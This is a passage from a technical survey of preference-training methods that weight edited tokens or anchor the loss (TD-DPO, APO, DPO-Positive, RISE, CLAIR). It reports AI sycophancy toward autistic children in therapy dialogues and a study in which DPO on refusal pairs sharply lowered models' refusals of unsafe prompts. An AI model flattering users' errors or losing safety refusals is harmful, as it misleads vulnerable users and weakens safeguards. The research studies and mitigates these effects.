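Several studies from 2026 question parts of this approach. *P²-DPO* (2026) groups RLHF-V with other fine-grained data strategies for DPO and objects to preference data from external sources. Such data is off-policy, meaning the model being trained didn't produce it, and DPO learns from it inefficiently because the DPO objective keeps the model near its starting point. The objection applies less to a minimal edit than to a fresh reference answer, because most of the edited text is still the model's own.

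*When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) weights whole pairs instead of tokens. It gives the lowest weight to pairs that are nearly identical or simple rephrasings, on the grounds that they teach the model little. A minimal edit can still be informative if it changes the meaning. For example, changing "two dogs" to "one dog" alters very little text but reverses whether the description is true. A rule that measured informativeness by edit distance would therefore discard the pairs that Yu and colleagues collected.

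In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on its own current descriptions, without corrections. They first recorded which of 160 kinds of object appear in each of 5,000 images. During training, a program splits each description into parts of sentences and checks the objects named in each part against this record. A part that names an absent object gets a penalty, a part that names only present objects gets a reward, and a part that names no objects gets a small penalty. Each token takes the score of its part, so the scores resemble token labels made without an editor.

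Long and colleagues tested credit assignment at different levels of detail. When they rewarded whole responses for a low hallucination rate, the rate fell to 4%, largely because the model mentioned fewer objects. When they assigned credit to individual objects, training became unstable, and hallucinations rose along with coverage. Assigning credit to parts of sentences avoided both problems. It raised a combined score for accuracy and coverage on the AMBER benchmark from 76.5 to 82.8, while plain DPO reached 77.7. They did not include edit-weighted DPO in the comparison.

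Given these results, RLHF-V may also have improved by saying less, but the evidence is mixed. Its score for informative answers on MMHal-Bench rose from 33.4 to 40.0. On another benchmark, its conversation score rose from 89.3 to 93.1, but its detailed description score fell from 79.7 to 75.3 and its complex reasoning score from 97.7 to 91.6.

### TD-DPO: weights on the rejected response

Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *TD-DPO*, trained Chinese-language models to play the clinician in therapy dialogues with autistic children. They wanted to correct sycophancy. For example, the model agrees when a child says that excavators have wings, or goes along when the child changes the subject. A clinician would avoid rewarding the mistake and repeat or simplify the question.

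To build the pairs, GPT-4.1 wrote a wrong or evasive reply for the child, and a dialogue model answered it. GPT-4.1 then made the smallest edit that would fix the answer if it was sycophantic, or spoil it if it was sound. An expert removed about 9% of the pairs, leaving 912 for training and 182 for testing.

TD-DPO finds the shared passages by repeatedly taking the longest string that both responses contain. In the rejected response, it gives edited tokens a weight of 2 and shared tokens 0.5. Every token in the chosen response keeps a weight of 1. Bad tokens thus count twice as much as good ones, whereas in FIGA they count half as much. The heavier penalty may be safe because DPO's gradient fades.

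The table gives the share of test responses that were free of sycophancy, as judged by GPT-4.1 and by a human expert.

| Model | Before preference training (GPT-4.1) | DPO (GPT-4.1) | TD-DPO (GPT-4.1) | DPO (expert) | TD-DPO (expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 61.0% | 78.6% | 88.5% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 63.7% | 79.7% | 89.0% | 81.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 87.9% | 92.9% |

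TD-DPO gained 18, 17 and 10 responses out of 182 on the three models when GPT-4.1 was the judge. This is much stronger evidence for weighting than RLHF-V's three responses. However, the lead on Qwen shrinks to three responses when DeepSeek-V4 is the judge. Lai and colleagues also used a $\beta$ of 0.08 for every method, which may not have been the best setting for plain DPO.

The rejected responses matter more here than they did for FIGA. Fine-tuning Qwen on the chosen responses alone raised its score from 58.2% to only 68.1%, far below plain DPO. The model already tends to agree with the child, and training on good answers alone evidently does not remove that tendency.

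Weights from sources other than edits did not always work as well. Some methods take the weights from the model's attention as it compares two responses, as in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Others use the model's confidence. Lai and colleagues tested ConfPO, a confidence-based method that trains on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and it reached 70.3% on Qwen. Those tokens overlapped with the edited ones only slightly more than a random selection of the same size would.

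### Why plain DPO ran on

The model trained with plain DPO corrected the child about the excavator, but then repeated "What type of machine is it?" over and over. Its responses on the test set averaged 17.8 tokens, compared with 9.5 before preference training and 7.8 with TD-DPO. About 10% of the plain DPO responses had 30 tokens or more, compared with 0.5% of the TD-DPO responses.

Lai and colleagues traced this to the end-of-text token, which a model generates to stop. They fed each model a reference answer and measured the probability it gave this token where the answer ended. Plain DPO had lowered this probability well below its value before preference training, while TD-DPO had left it almost unchanged. The two methods had changed the probabilities of the reference answer's edited tokens by similar amounts, but plain DPO had changed those of the shared tokens more.

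Both findings are consistent with the derivation. Both responses finish with the end-of-text token, which always comes after the first edit, so its gradients from the two responses don't fully cancel. Plain DPO raises the probability of stopping after the chosen text and lowers it after the rejected text. When the two texts are short and similar, lowering the probability of stopping after the rejected text can easily lower it after the chosen text too.

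Even without edit weights, SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides each response's log-probability by its length, also produced hardly any repetition on Qwen. Its responses averaged 7.9 tokens, but only 77.5% of them were free of sycophancy.

### The net push on the shared opening

An appendix to TD-DPO compares several ways of placing the weights, all on Qwen. The fourth column of the table comes from subtracting the rejected-side weight from the chosen-side weight and is not from Lai and colleagues.

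| Variant | Shared tokens, chosen side | Shared tokens, rejected side | Net weight on the opening | Free of sycophancy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 | 0 | 86.8% | 17.8 |
| Full masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87.9% | 9.3 |
| Weights on both responses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 90.1% | 11.0 |
| Weights on the chosen response only | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 80.8% | 17.2 |
| Weights on the rejected response only (TD-DPO) | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 92.3% | 7.8 |

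Lai and colleagues describe the 0.5 as a way to reduce interference from shared tokens. In the opening it does something else. A token there has the same term $d_t$ in both responses, and one-sided weights leave

$$1 \cdot d_t - 0.5 \cdot d_t = 0.5\, d_t$$

so training raises the probability of the opening, where plain DPO would leave it alone. In effect, TD-DPO adds a half-strength dose of supervised fine-tuning on the text before the first edit. Weighting only the chosen response reverses the sign. Training then lowers the probability of an opening that belongs to the correct answer as much as to the wrong one.

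The three weighted variants rank as this explanation predicts, in both sycophancy and length. The explanation is inferred from the formula and three training runs, so it needs a direct test, such as adding a small supervised term on the opening to plain DPO. The evidence from CPO, a related method that adds a supervised term on the whole chosen response but drops the reference model, is unclear. CPO reached 86.8% on Llama, well above DPO, but only 80.8% on Qwen, well below DPO.

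If the inference is right, the variant that applies the edit weights to both responses gives the cleanest measure of the weights' effect. It beat plain DPO by 3.3 points, or six responses. One-sided weights added another four responses.

Full masking removes the shared tokens from the loss, and it gained only two responses over plain DPO. Lai and colleagues conclude that shared tokens keep the model stable. Yakovleva and colleagues got very good results by training only on the corrected spans, but their objective included a separate term to preserve the uncorrected text.

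### How minimal the edits were

Lai and colleagues also rebuilt the training pairs without telling GPT-4.1 to keep its changes small. TD-DPO's score on Qwen fell from 92.3% to 87.9%, and plain DPO's from 86.8% to 84.1%. Minimal edits therefore help both losses and help the weighted one more, as expected if the weights depend on clean labels. Without the instruction, the chosen responses also grew from 16 characters to 23, so the two sets differ in length as well as in how closely the responses in each pair match.

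Even with the instruction, these pairs are an odd test of minimal editing. The responses average 13 to 16 Chinese characters, about one short sentence, and their measured similarity is only 37%. For evasive replies it is 26%, because the model has to drop the child's new topic and return to its own question. In a typical pair, most of the text is edited. Token weights are meant to solve the problem of a long response with only a few decisive words, which barely arises here.

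The choice of editor mattered as much as the choice of loss. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote the edits instead of GPT-4.1, the pairs were more alike (43%), but TD-DPO reached only 85.7%, slightly below plain DPO on GPT-4.1's edits. With DeepSeek-V3 as the editor, it reached 89.6%.

### Grammar correction

Grammar correction suits edit weighting better than most tasks do, because a good answer is by definition a minimal edit of the input, and a standard program can extract the edits. Language models tend to overcorrect, rewriting phrases that were already acceptable.

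In *Edit-Wise Preference Optimization for Grammatical Error Correction*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a model on corrected sentences, then used it to generate several corrections of each training sentence. They used the human correction as the chosen response and the model's correction with the largest edit distance from it as the rejected one. The two responses overlap heavily because both are revisions of the same sentence, although neither was made by editing the other.

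On LLaMA2-7B, edited tokens get a weight of 4 in both responses, and the first token of each edit gets 8. Liang and colleagues give the first token more weight because it influences what follows. In a trial, they corrected only that token in each faulty span and let the model continue, which scored 5 to 7 points higher than correcting the token and keeping the rest of the model's text. Dutulescu and colleagues, who compute weights from gradients rather than edits, also find that larger weights tend to fall near the point where a rejected response goes wrong. The loss also includes a margin of 1, by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

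The usual measure is $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision (how many of the proposed corrections are right) with recall (how many of the errors the model fixes) and gives precision more weight. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B on BEA-19, an English test set:

| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 67.6 | 72.3 |
| Plain DPO | 73.7 | 68.2 | 72.6 |
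| DPO with the margin, no edit weights | 74.4 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| Edit weights, no margin | 76.6 | 66.0 | 74.2 |
| Edit weights and margin | 77.4 | 65.9 | 74.8 |

The full method beat plain DPO by 1.0 to 4.4 points in all eight comparisons, which covered four models and four test sets in English and Chinese. Most of the gain comes from the edit weights, and only about 0.35 points come from the extra weight on first tokens. Adding the edit weights to three other preference losses raised their BEA-19 scores by 1 to 2 points. These consistent results are the best evidence that weighting edited tokens improves on plain DPO.

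The improvement comes from fewer overcorrections. On BEA-19, these fell from 1,450 with plain DPO to 1,111, while missed errors rose slightly, from 1,899 to 1,945. This is worthwhile for a grammar checker because a wrong correction does more harm than a missed one.

Liang and colleagues also tried the most obvious edited pair, with the learner's original sentence as the rejected response and its correction as the chosen one. Precision fell sharply to 33.8 and $F_{0.5}$ to 37.7. In this task the original sentence is also the prompt, so training against it teaches the model that leaving text unchanged is wrong. This problem also affects writing assistants that revise a user's draft, but not chatbots that answer questions.

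### Structured output

Minimal edits also suit the task of extracting records from text, here because the correct record is known. A script can make the rejected record by changing a single field, so no skilled editor is needed, and the changed tokens are certain to be errors.

*TAB-PO* uses a script to make the rejected records in its pairs. Some follow confusions that experts had noted, and others follow mistakes that the fine-tuned model made on held-out data, so the script most often swaps a label for one the model confuses with it. The script can also delete a record, add a false one or change a link between records.

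The loss that follows takes a different route from edit weighting. In its basic form it leaves every token in DPO at weight 1 and adds a supervised term on part of the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{t \,\in\, G} -\log \pi(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

$G$ is the set of tokens in the chosen response that the model currently gives a probability below 0.87, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If $G$ is empty, the term is zero. The edits determine the preference pair, but the extra training applies to every token in $G$, whether or not it was edited.

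The added term makes up for two weaknesses of DPO. The opening shared by both responses cancels out of the loss, so DPO cannot help the model with tokens it was unsure of there. DPO can also widen the gap between the preferred and rejected responses while making a correct token less likely, which is likelihood displacement at the level of a single token.

The main tests are PV-Miner, which classifies passages in messages between patients and clinicians, and SciERC, which extracts entities and relations from scientific abstracts. Scores are F1, which weights precision and recall equally, averaged over three runs. With Llama-3.3-70B on SciERC, the score for relations was 53.3 after supervised fine-tuning, 54.5 after plain DPO and 58.7 with *TAB-PO*. For coreference (recognising that two phrases refer to the same thing), the scores were 49.6, 50.6 and 60.8. Across six models, *TAB-PO* beat the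 best of six other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons.

Ablations on a 3-billion-parameter model show that the results depend heavily on the supervised term. Lowering the probability threshold from 0.87 to 0.25 cut the average PV-Miner score by 18 points, to well below the score from supervised fine-tuning alone. A likely reason is that, at the lower threshold, dividing by $|G|$ concentrates the whole term on a few tokens to which the model assigns very low probability. Raising the threshold to 0.95 made almost no difference on PV-Miner, and quadrupling $\lambda$ improved all three PV-Miner scores. As with FIGA and RLMEC, much of the benefit seems to come from making good tokens more likely.

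*TAB-PO* also tests optional token weights, which are higher for labels, quoted passages and links. These tokens make up about 20% of a PV-Miner record and 13% of a SciERC record. The weights raised all seven scores by 0.1 to 1.5 points, with the largest gain on PV-Miner's most detailed labels.

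## Editing to make the pair, then comparing whole responses

Editing a response before training can also produce a pair so closely matched that a whole-response loss may not need token labels. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue this and test it on four kinds of preference pair.

### Contrastive revisions

CLAIR stands for contrastive learning from AI revisions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being aligned, answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. GPT-4-turbo then revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while keeping most of it intact. The revision becomes the chosen response.

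In one published example, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, and the model writes that two of them are in Paris. The revision corrects the number to three. It also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital, which doesn't correct any error, and drops the question at the end of the model's answer.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built three other datasets from the same 32,000 prompts:

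| Pairs | Rejected response | Chosen response | Shared tokens | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's answer | GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Llama's answer | Another answer from Llama, which GPT-4-turbo prefers | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Another model's answer | A different model's answer, which a judge prefers | 18% | 1,203 |
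| Stronger Preferred | Llama's answer | A fresh answer from GPT-4-turbo | 24% | 1,607 |

Stronger Preferred is the most useful comparison for CLAIR because GPT-4-turbo writes the chosen response in both. Any advantage CLAIR has over Stronger Preferred must therefore come from revising an existing response instead of writing a new one.

The revisions are hardly minimal, though. On average, the character difference between a revision and its original is only 12% smaller than the difference between two answers that Llama wrote independently. CLAIR is therefore a test of revision by a better writer, and only loosely a test of small corrections.

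### Anchoring the two probabilities

The other half of the proposal changes the loss. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta$ times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO trains only the gap $r_w - r_l$, which can widen while both probabilities rise or while both fall. Anchored preference optimization (APO) also specifies which way each should move. It has two main variants:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

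$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. Which is better depends on how the model's own answers compare with the pair. If the model writes answers worth 9 out of 10 and the pair is an 8 and a 6, APO-zero makes the model worse by making the 8 more likely.

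The anchoring in APO-zero comes from the gradient multiplier on each response, $\beta\,\delta(r)$, where $\delta(r) = \sigma(r)(1-\sigma(r))$. This function peaks at 0.25 when $r$ is zero and shrinks as $r$ moves away from zero in either direction. Both rewards are zero at the start of training, so on the first step APO-zero pushes in exactly the same direction as DPO, at half the strength, and offers no protection.

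The two losses diverge later. Suppose the reward of the chosen response has fallen to −1 and that of the rejected response to −4. DPO applies the same multiplier to both, $0.047\beta$. APO-zero pushes the chosen response up with $0.197\beta$ and the rejected one down with only $0.018\beta$, so the upward push is now eleven times as strong. The two pushes therefore no longer cancel on the shared opening, which gains probability much as it does in TD-DPO.

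At the start of training, APO-down's two terms cancel on the chosen response, so it lowers only the rejected response's likelihood. As the gap between the two responses grows, the second term weakens and the first starts to lower the chosen response's likelihood too.

### What the revisions achieved

The table shows the gain in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of hard questions with known answers. Each cell gives the gain at the best of 18 checkpoints, first on the June 2024 version and then on the August version. Llama scored 41.5% and 40.5% on them before training.

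| Pairs | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 / 5.05 | 0.95 / 2.70 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 / 5.20 | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 / 4.30 | −1.95 / 2.85 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 / −3.10 | 2.45 / 5.05 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

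With APO-zero, the revisions gave the largest gain on both versions, and on the June version they closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. Fresh answers from GPT-4-turbo made the model worse under the same loss, which is good evidence that revising matters and a stronger writer alone is not enough. As predicted, APO-down, the other form of APO, did best on the off-policy pairs, where models weaker than Llama had written about 80% of the chosen responses.

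With plain DPO, the revisions did much worse than the on-policy pairs on the June version and slightly worse on the August one. So, at least in this experiment, the case for editing without token labels depends on repairing the loss.

Picking the best of 18 checkpoints by test score also inflates the results of runs whose scores fluctuate more. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.9 points on the June version and 4.4 on the August version, while the best result from any other dataset was 1.6 and 3.5. Averaging cuts its June lead from 3.0 points to 1.3, and its August lead is below one point by either measure. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, the on-policy pairs with APO-down gained more than CLAIR with APO-zero, 7.6 points compared with 5.1.

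### Why DPO can fail on nearly identical pairs

According to *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), Pal and colleagues observed that the chosen response became less probable under DPO when the edit distance within each pair was small. They raised this in 2024, when they proposed a variant called DPO-Positive. The finding is awkward for anyone who makes pairs by editing, because they aim to keep that distance small.

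The shared tokens after the edit can cause the loss. Suppose the two answers are "aluminum." and "iron.", each a word token followed by the same full stop. The model gives "aluminum" a probability of 98% and "iron" 1%. It gives the full stop 90% after "aluminum" but 60% after "iron", where it often continues the answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that any change to the full stop's score after one word changes its score after the other by the same amount.

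Raising the log-probability of a token pushes its score up by $1-p$. The chosen answer therefore pushes the score of the full stop up by 0.1, and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.4. The net change is −0.3, and the alternatives to the full stop gain 0.3. For the first token the $p$ terms cancel, so "aluminum" gains 1 and "iron" loses 1. One DPO step with an overall multiplier of 1 gives:

| | Before | After |
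|---|---|---|
| "aluminum" | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Full stop after "aluminum" | 90.0% | 83.2% |
| **Chosen answer** | **88.2%** | **82.7%** |
| "iron" | 1.0% | 0.14% |
| Full stop after "iron" | 60.0% | 45.2% |
| **Rejected answer** | **0.60%** | **0.06%** |

The loss has fallen because the gap has widened, but the right answer is less likely than before. The edited token's probability was already near its maximum, so it could not rise enough to offset the fall in the full stop's probability.

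The example depends on the full stop being more likely after the right word. If it were more likely after the wrong one, the chosen answer would gain on both tokens. In a real network, the change also carries over only partly. But the condition is plausible, because correct text often makes its continuation easier to predict.

Yuan and colleagues give the general rule. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After a small DPO step, the log-probability of the chosen response changes in proportion to

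$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

The chosen response loses probability when the inner product exceeds the squared length of its own gradient, as in the example, where the two values are 0.051 and 0.021. Yuan and colleagues show, in simplified models, that the inner product grows as the two responses share more tokens. They also find that it can be small or even negative for individual tokens when it is large for the whole response. They therefore propose a token mask as one remedy, but this brings back the token weights that a good pair was supposed to make unnecessary.

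### Likelihood displacement

The effect also has causes other than shared tokens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named it likelihood displacement and produced it with single-token responses, where nothing follows the edit. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. The table shows averages over ten such prompts, with the chosen token's probability taken at the point of its largest fall.

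| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

A shift in probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but Razin and colleagues call a shift from "No" to "Yes" catastrophic displacement. It tended to happen when the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing.

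In their explanation, a model computes a hidden vector from the text so far and scores each token by the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two token vectors are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and the result may point in a different direction from the chosen token's vector.

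Suppose "No" has the vector (2, 1), "Never" has (3, −1) and "Yes" has (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2). A training step in that direction lowers the score of "Never", the rejected token, by 5 as intended, but it leaves the score of "No" unchanged and raises the score of "Yes", the opposite answer, by 4.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors at each position, giving $H_w$ for the chosen response and $H_l$ for the rejected one. Their similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), is

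$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

They sorted two preference datasets by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. When they sorted by edit distance instead, the ranking did not predict this loss, and chosen responses gained probability in nearly every group.

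That result weakens Pal and colleagues' diagnosis but doesn't refute it. The responses in these datasets were generated separately, so even the pairs closest in edit distance may not resemble a long answer and a copy with one word corrected. Hidden vectors of different responses usually have positive inner products, so CHES tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. Corrections that cut text may therefore be riskier than corrections that add it, but nobody seems to have checked this.

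In the most worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues had two chat models each generate two responses to unsafe prompts, then trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals. Training cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, although nothing in the data rewarded compliance. The responses in each pair were generated independently, but an editor who polishes the wording of a sound refusal would also produce a pair of refusals. An edit that turns compliance into refusal should be safer, because the two texts then differ in meaning.

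### Repairs to the loss

DPO-Positive adds a penalty inside the sigmoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda\max(0, -r_w)\big)$$

The penalty is zero until the chosen response falls below its starting probability. From then on, the upward push on that response is $1+\lambda$ times as strong. In the aluminum example, with small steps, any $\lambda$ above about 1.5 would reverse the decline. Pal and colleagues used values from 5 to 500, according to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024).

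Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking DPO* that the penalty does not change where the loss is lowest. Driving the probability of the rejected response to zero still minimizes it, whatever positive probability the chosen response has. They propose replacing the rejected response's probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

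The mixture never falls below $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability soon does little to reduce the loss. For a single pair whose loss never rises, the chosen response keeps at least $(1-\lambda)$ of its original probability. This guarantee is modest, since with $\lambda$ at 0.5 the chosen response may still lose half its probability.

A simpler fix is to add a supervised term on the chosen response, but this term can easily outweigh DPO's own loss. With the common settings of $\beta$ = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the added term, the supervised term initially pushes up the chosen response twenty times as hard as DPO does, and the ratio grows as DPO's gradient shrinks. Cho and colleagues find that weights of 0.1 or less leave DPO's behavior unchanged, while a weight of 10 pulls the model far from its reference. In Razin and colleagues' experiment,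 a supervised term stopped the fall in refusals, but keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals more.

The evidence for each repair on edited pairs varies a good deal. APO-zero has been tested most directly, since D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran it and DPO on the same revisions, but the margin between them was 7.1 points on one version of the benchmark and 0.9 on the other.

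Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used APO-zero on much closer pairs in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*. They wanted models to shorten their descriptions of a thing once both speakers know what it is, as people do. They used television scripts to make about 21,000 pairs that differ in one noun phrase, and then made more pairs that differ in a single marker token. They chose APO-zero to avoid likelihood displacement. In a repeated description game, the trained Gemma model shortened its messages by 26% and the trained Llama model by 14%, with almost no change in general ability. The study shows that models can learn from nearly identical pairs with an anchored loss, but none of its main ablations uses DPO, so it doesn't show that DPO would have failed.

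The underlying problem remains. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) again reports that the chosen and rejected responses lose probability together, in a small model trained on Anthropic's preference data, and proposes another fix.

### RISE: editing correct solutions into wrong ones

An editor who corrects a response has to know the right answer. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement with a method called RISE, which takes a correct solution to a mathematics problem and prompts the model that wrote it to insert a mistake. Almost any change to a number or symbol makes the solution wrong, so even a small model can do this.

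The model first samples five solutions to a problem. One correct and one incorrect solution form an ordinary independent pair. The model then replaces, swaps or deletes a few tokens, typically about ten, in each step of the correct solution. These edits introduce mistakes like those models often make, such as a miscalculation, a wrong substitution or a dropped term. A Levenshtein filter discards any step that has changed too much. Each remaining edited pair consists of a correct step and its incorrect version.

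RISE trains on both kinds of pair with DPO. It adds a supervised term, with a weight of 0.05, only when the correct text has become less likely than under the reference model. The ablations separate the contributions:

| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| Independent pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
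| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both, without the supervised term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |
| Both, with it (RISE) | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

Edited pairs worked about as well as independent ones, and combining the two kinds added roughly one more point. The gains shrank to about a point or less on models with around 70 billion parameters. More edits did not always help, since Qwen did best with one edited step per problem and got worse with each additional one.

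The fourth row matters most for the dispute over DPO. Without the supervised term, accuracy fell by at most half a point, so the breakdown that the term was meant to prevent did not occur. This may be partly because the pairs are short. Each covers one step of a solution, which leaves little shared text after the edit. The independent pairs may also have steadied training. CH-Wang and colleagues, however, saw DPO break down on their short edits.

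RISE also removes a doubt that hangs over CLAIR. The same model writes both versions, so a stronger editor can't account for the gain.

### Edited responses in released models

For Llama 3, Meta used edits that improved responses and edits that made them worse. For part of its text data, annotators improved the response they had chosen, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) ranks the edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. Each of these examples contains an edited pair and an independent pair. For the version of the model that handles images, annotators could correct inaccuracies in the chosen response, because visual tasks tolerate few errors. Meta also had a language model insert subtle mistakes into good training examples, such as a changed object or a slip in a calculation, and used the altered versions as rejected responses. RISE uses the same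 idea. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues remark that Meta's human revisions seem meant to raise quality more than to keep the contrast small.

Two later training reports use the repaired losses. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) uses DPO-Positive and cites its advantage on pairs with small edit distances. *EngGPT2* (2026) uses APO on about a billion tokens of preference data, but its pairs come from two models of very different size, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, answering the same prompts. This setup is closer to Stronger Preferred than to CLAIR. Neither report includes a comparison that separates the effect of the loss from that of the data.

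### What would make token weights unnecessary

The missing experiment would train on one fixed set of edited pairs and independently vary the loss (plain DPO, APO-zero, or DPO with a supervised term) and the token weights (equal, or higher on edited tokens). Each combination would need its own tuned $\beta$ and several runs, with the checkpoint chosen on separate data.

If higher weights on edited tokens improved plain DPO but not APO-zero, they would only have been compensating for a faulty whole-response loss. If they improved both by similar amounts, they would have an effect that anchoring does not provide. The researchers should also record the probabilities of edited and shared tokens separately, since APO-zero may succeed partly by making the shared text more likely, as a supervised term would. Yakovleva and colleagues held the texts fixed in this way, but they compared two supervised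 losses.

The choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of loss. Token weights should matter most when a short correction comes early in a long response. CLAIR's revisions change too much of the text for the weights to single out much, and RISE's steps end soon after the edit. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest making several versions of CLAIR with increasingly heavy revisions, which would show how the effect of token weights changes with the size of the edit. The human corrections in RLHF-V already cover the light end of that range.

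## Edits made by users and translators in their own work

CLAIR, RISE and RLHF-V all rely on edits that researchers commissioned for training. People also correct machine-written text for their own purposes. An office worker fixes a drafted email before sending it, and a translator corrects a machine translation before publication. Misra and colleagues argue for training on these edits instead of paying annotators for judgements. The edits accumulate as people use the system, and the people making them need the text to be right.

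### Three readings of one edit

Suppose a model drafts "I am writing to inform you that the meeting is on Tuesday", and the user shortens it to "The meeting is on Tuesday". Training can treat this edit as:

- a demonstration, by fine-tuning the model to write the short version;
- a preference, by running DPO with the short version as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one;
- a cost, by recording that the draft needed seven deletions, fitting a model that predicts this number for new drafts, and using reinforcement learning to lower it.

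The readings of an edit differ most when the user accepts a draft unchanged. The draft is a good demonstration and has an edit distance of zero, but it is useless as a preference pair. The two texts are identical, so the gap between their log-ratios is always zero and the pair adds nothing to the DPO gradient.

Imitation and preference learning also differ when the user fixes only some of the draft's faults. Imitation copies the faults that remain, while a preference requires only that the edited text be better than the draft. *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims) built a general theory of learning on this weaker assumption, with search engines as an example. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) extended it to language models trained with DPO.

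### The balance assumption

To compare the three readings, Misra and colleagues need a model of how users edit. Their data are logs of a context $x$, a draft $y$ from the reference model, and the user's version $y'$. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the user turns $y$ into $y'$, and $c(x,y)$ the edit distance to expect for the draft $y$. The ideal model keeps this cost low without moving far from the reference model:

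$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

Misra and colleagues then assume that users satisfy a balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal model is three times as likely to write "aluminum" as "iron", users must be three times as likely to change "iron" to "aluminum" as the reverse.

This assumption turns edits into preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, as DPO requires. A log can contain the same two texts in either order, since the model may draft $y$ and the user change it to $y'$, or the other way round. The probability that $y'$ is the edited version is therefore

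$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x,y) - c(x,y')}{\beta}\right)$$

with $x$ omitted from the middle expression. Suppose the reference model writes "iron" 60% of the time and "aluminum" 20%, and users change "iron" to "aluminum" in 90% of cases and "aluminum" to "iron" in 30%. The log then contains the first change with probability 0.54 and the second with probability 0.06, so "aluminum" wins 90% of these pairs.

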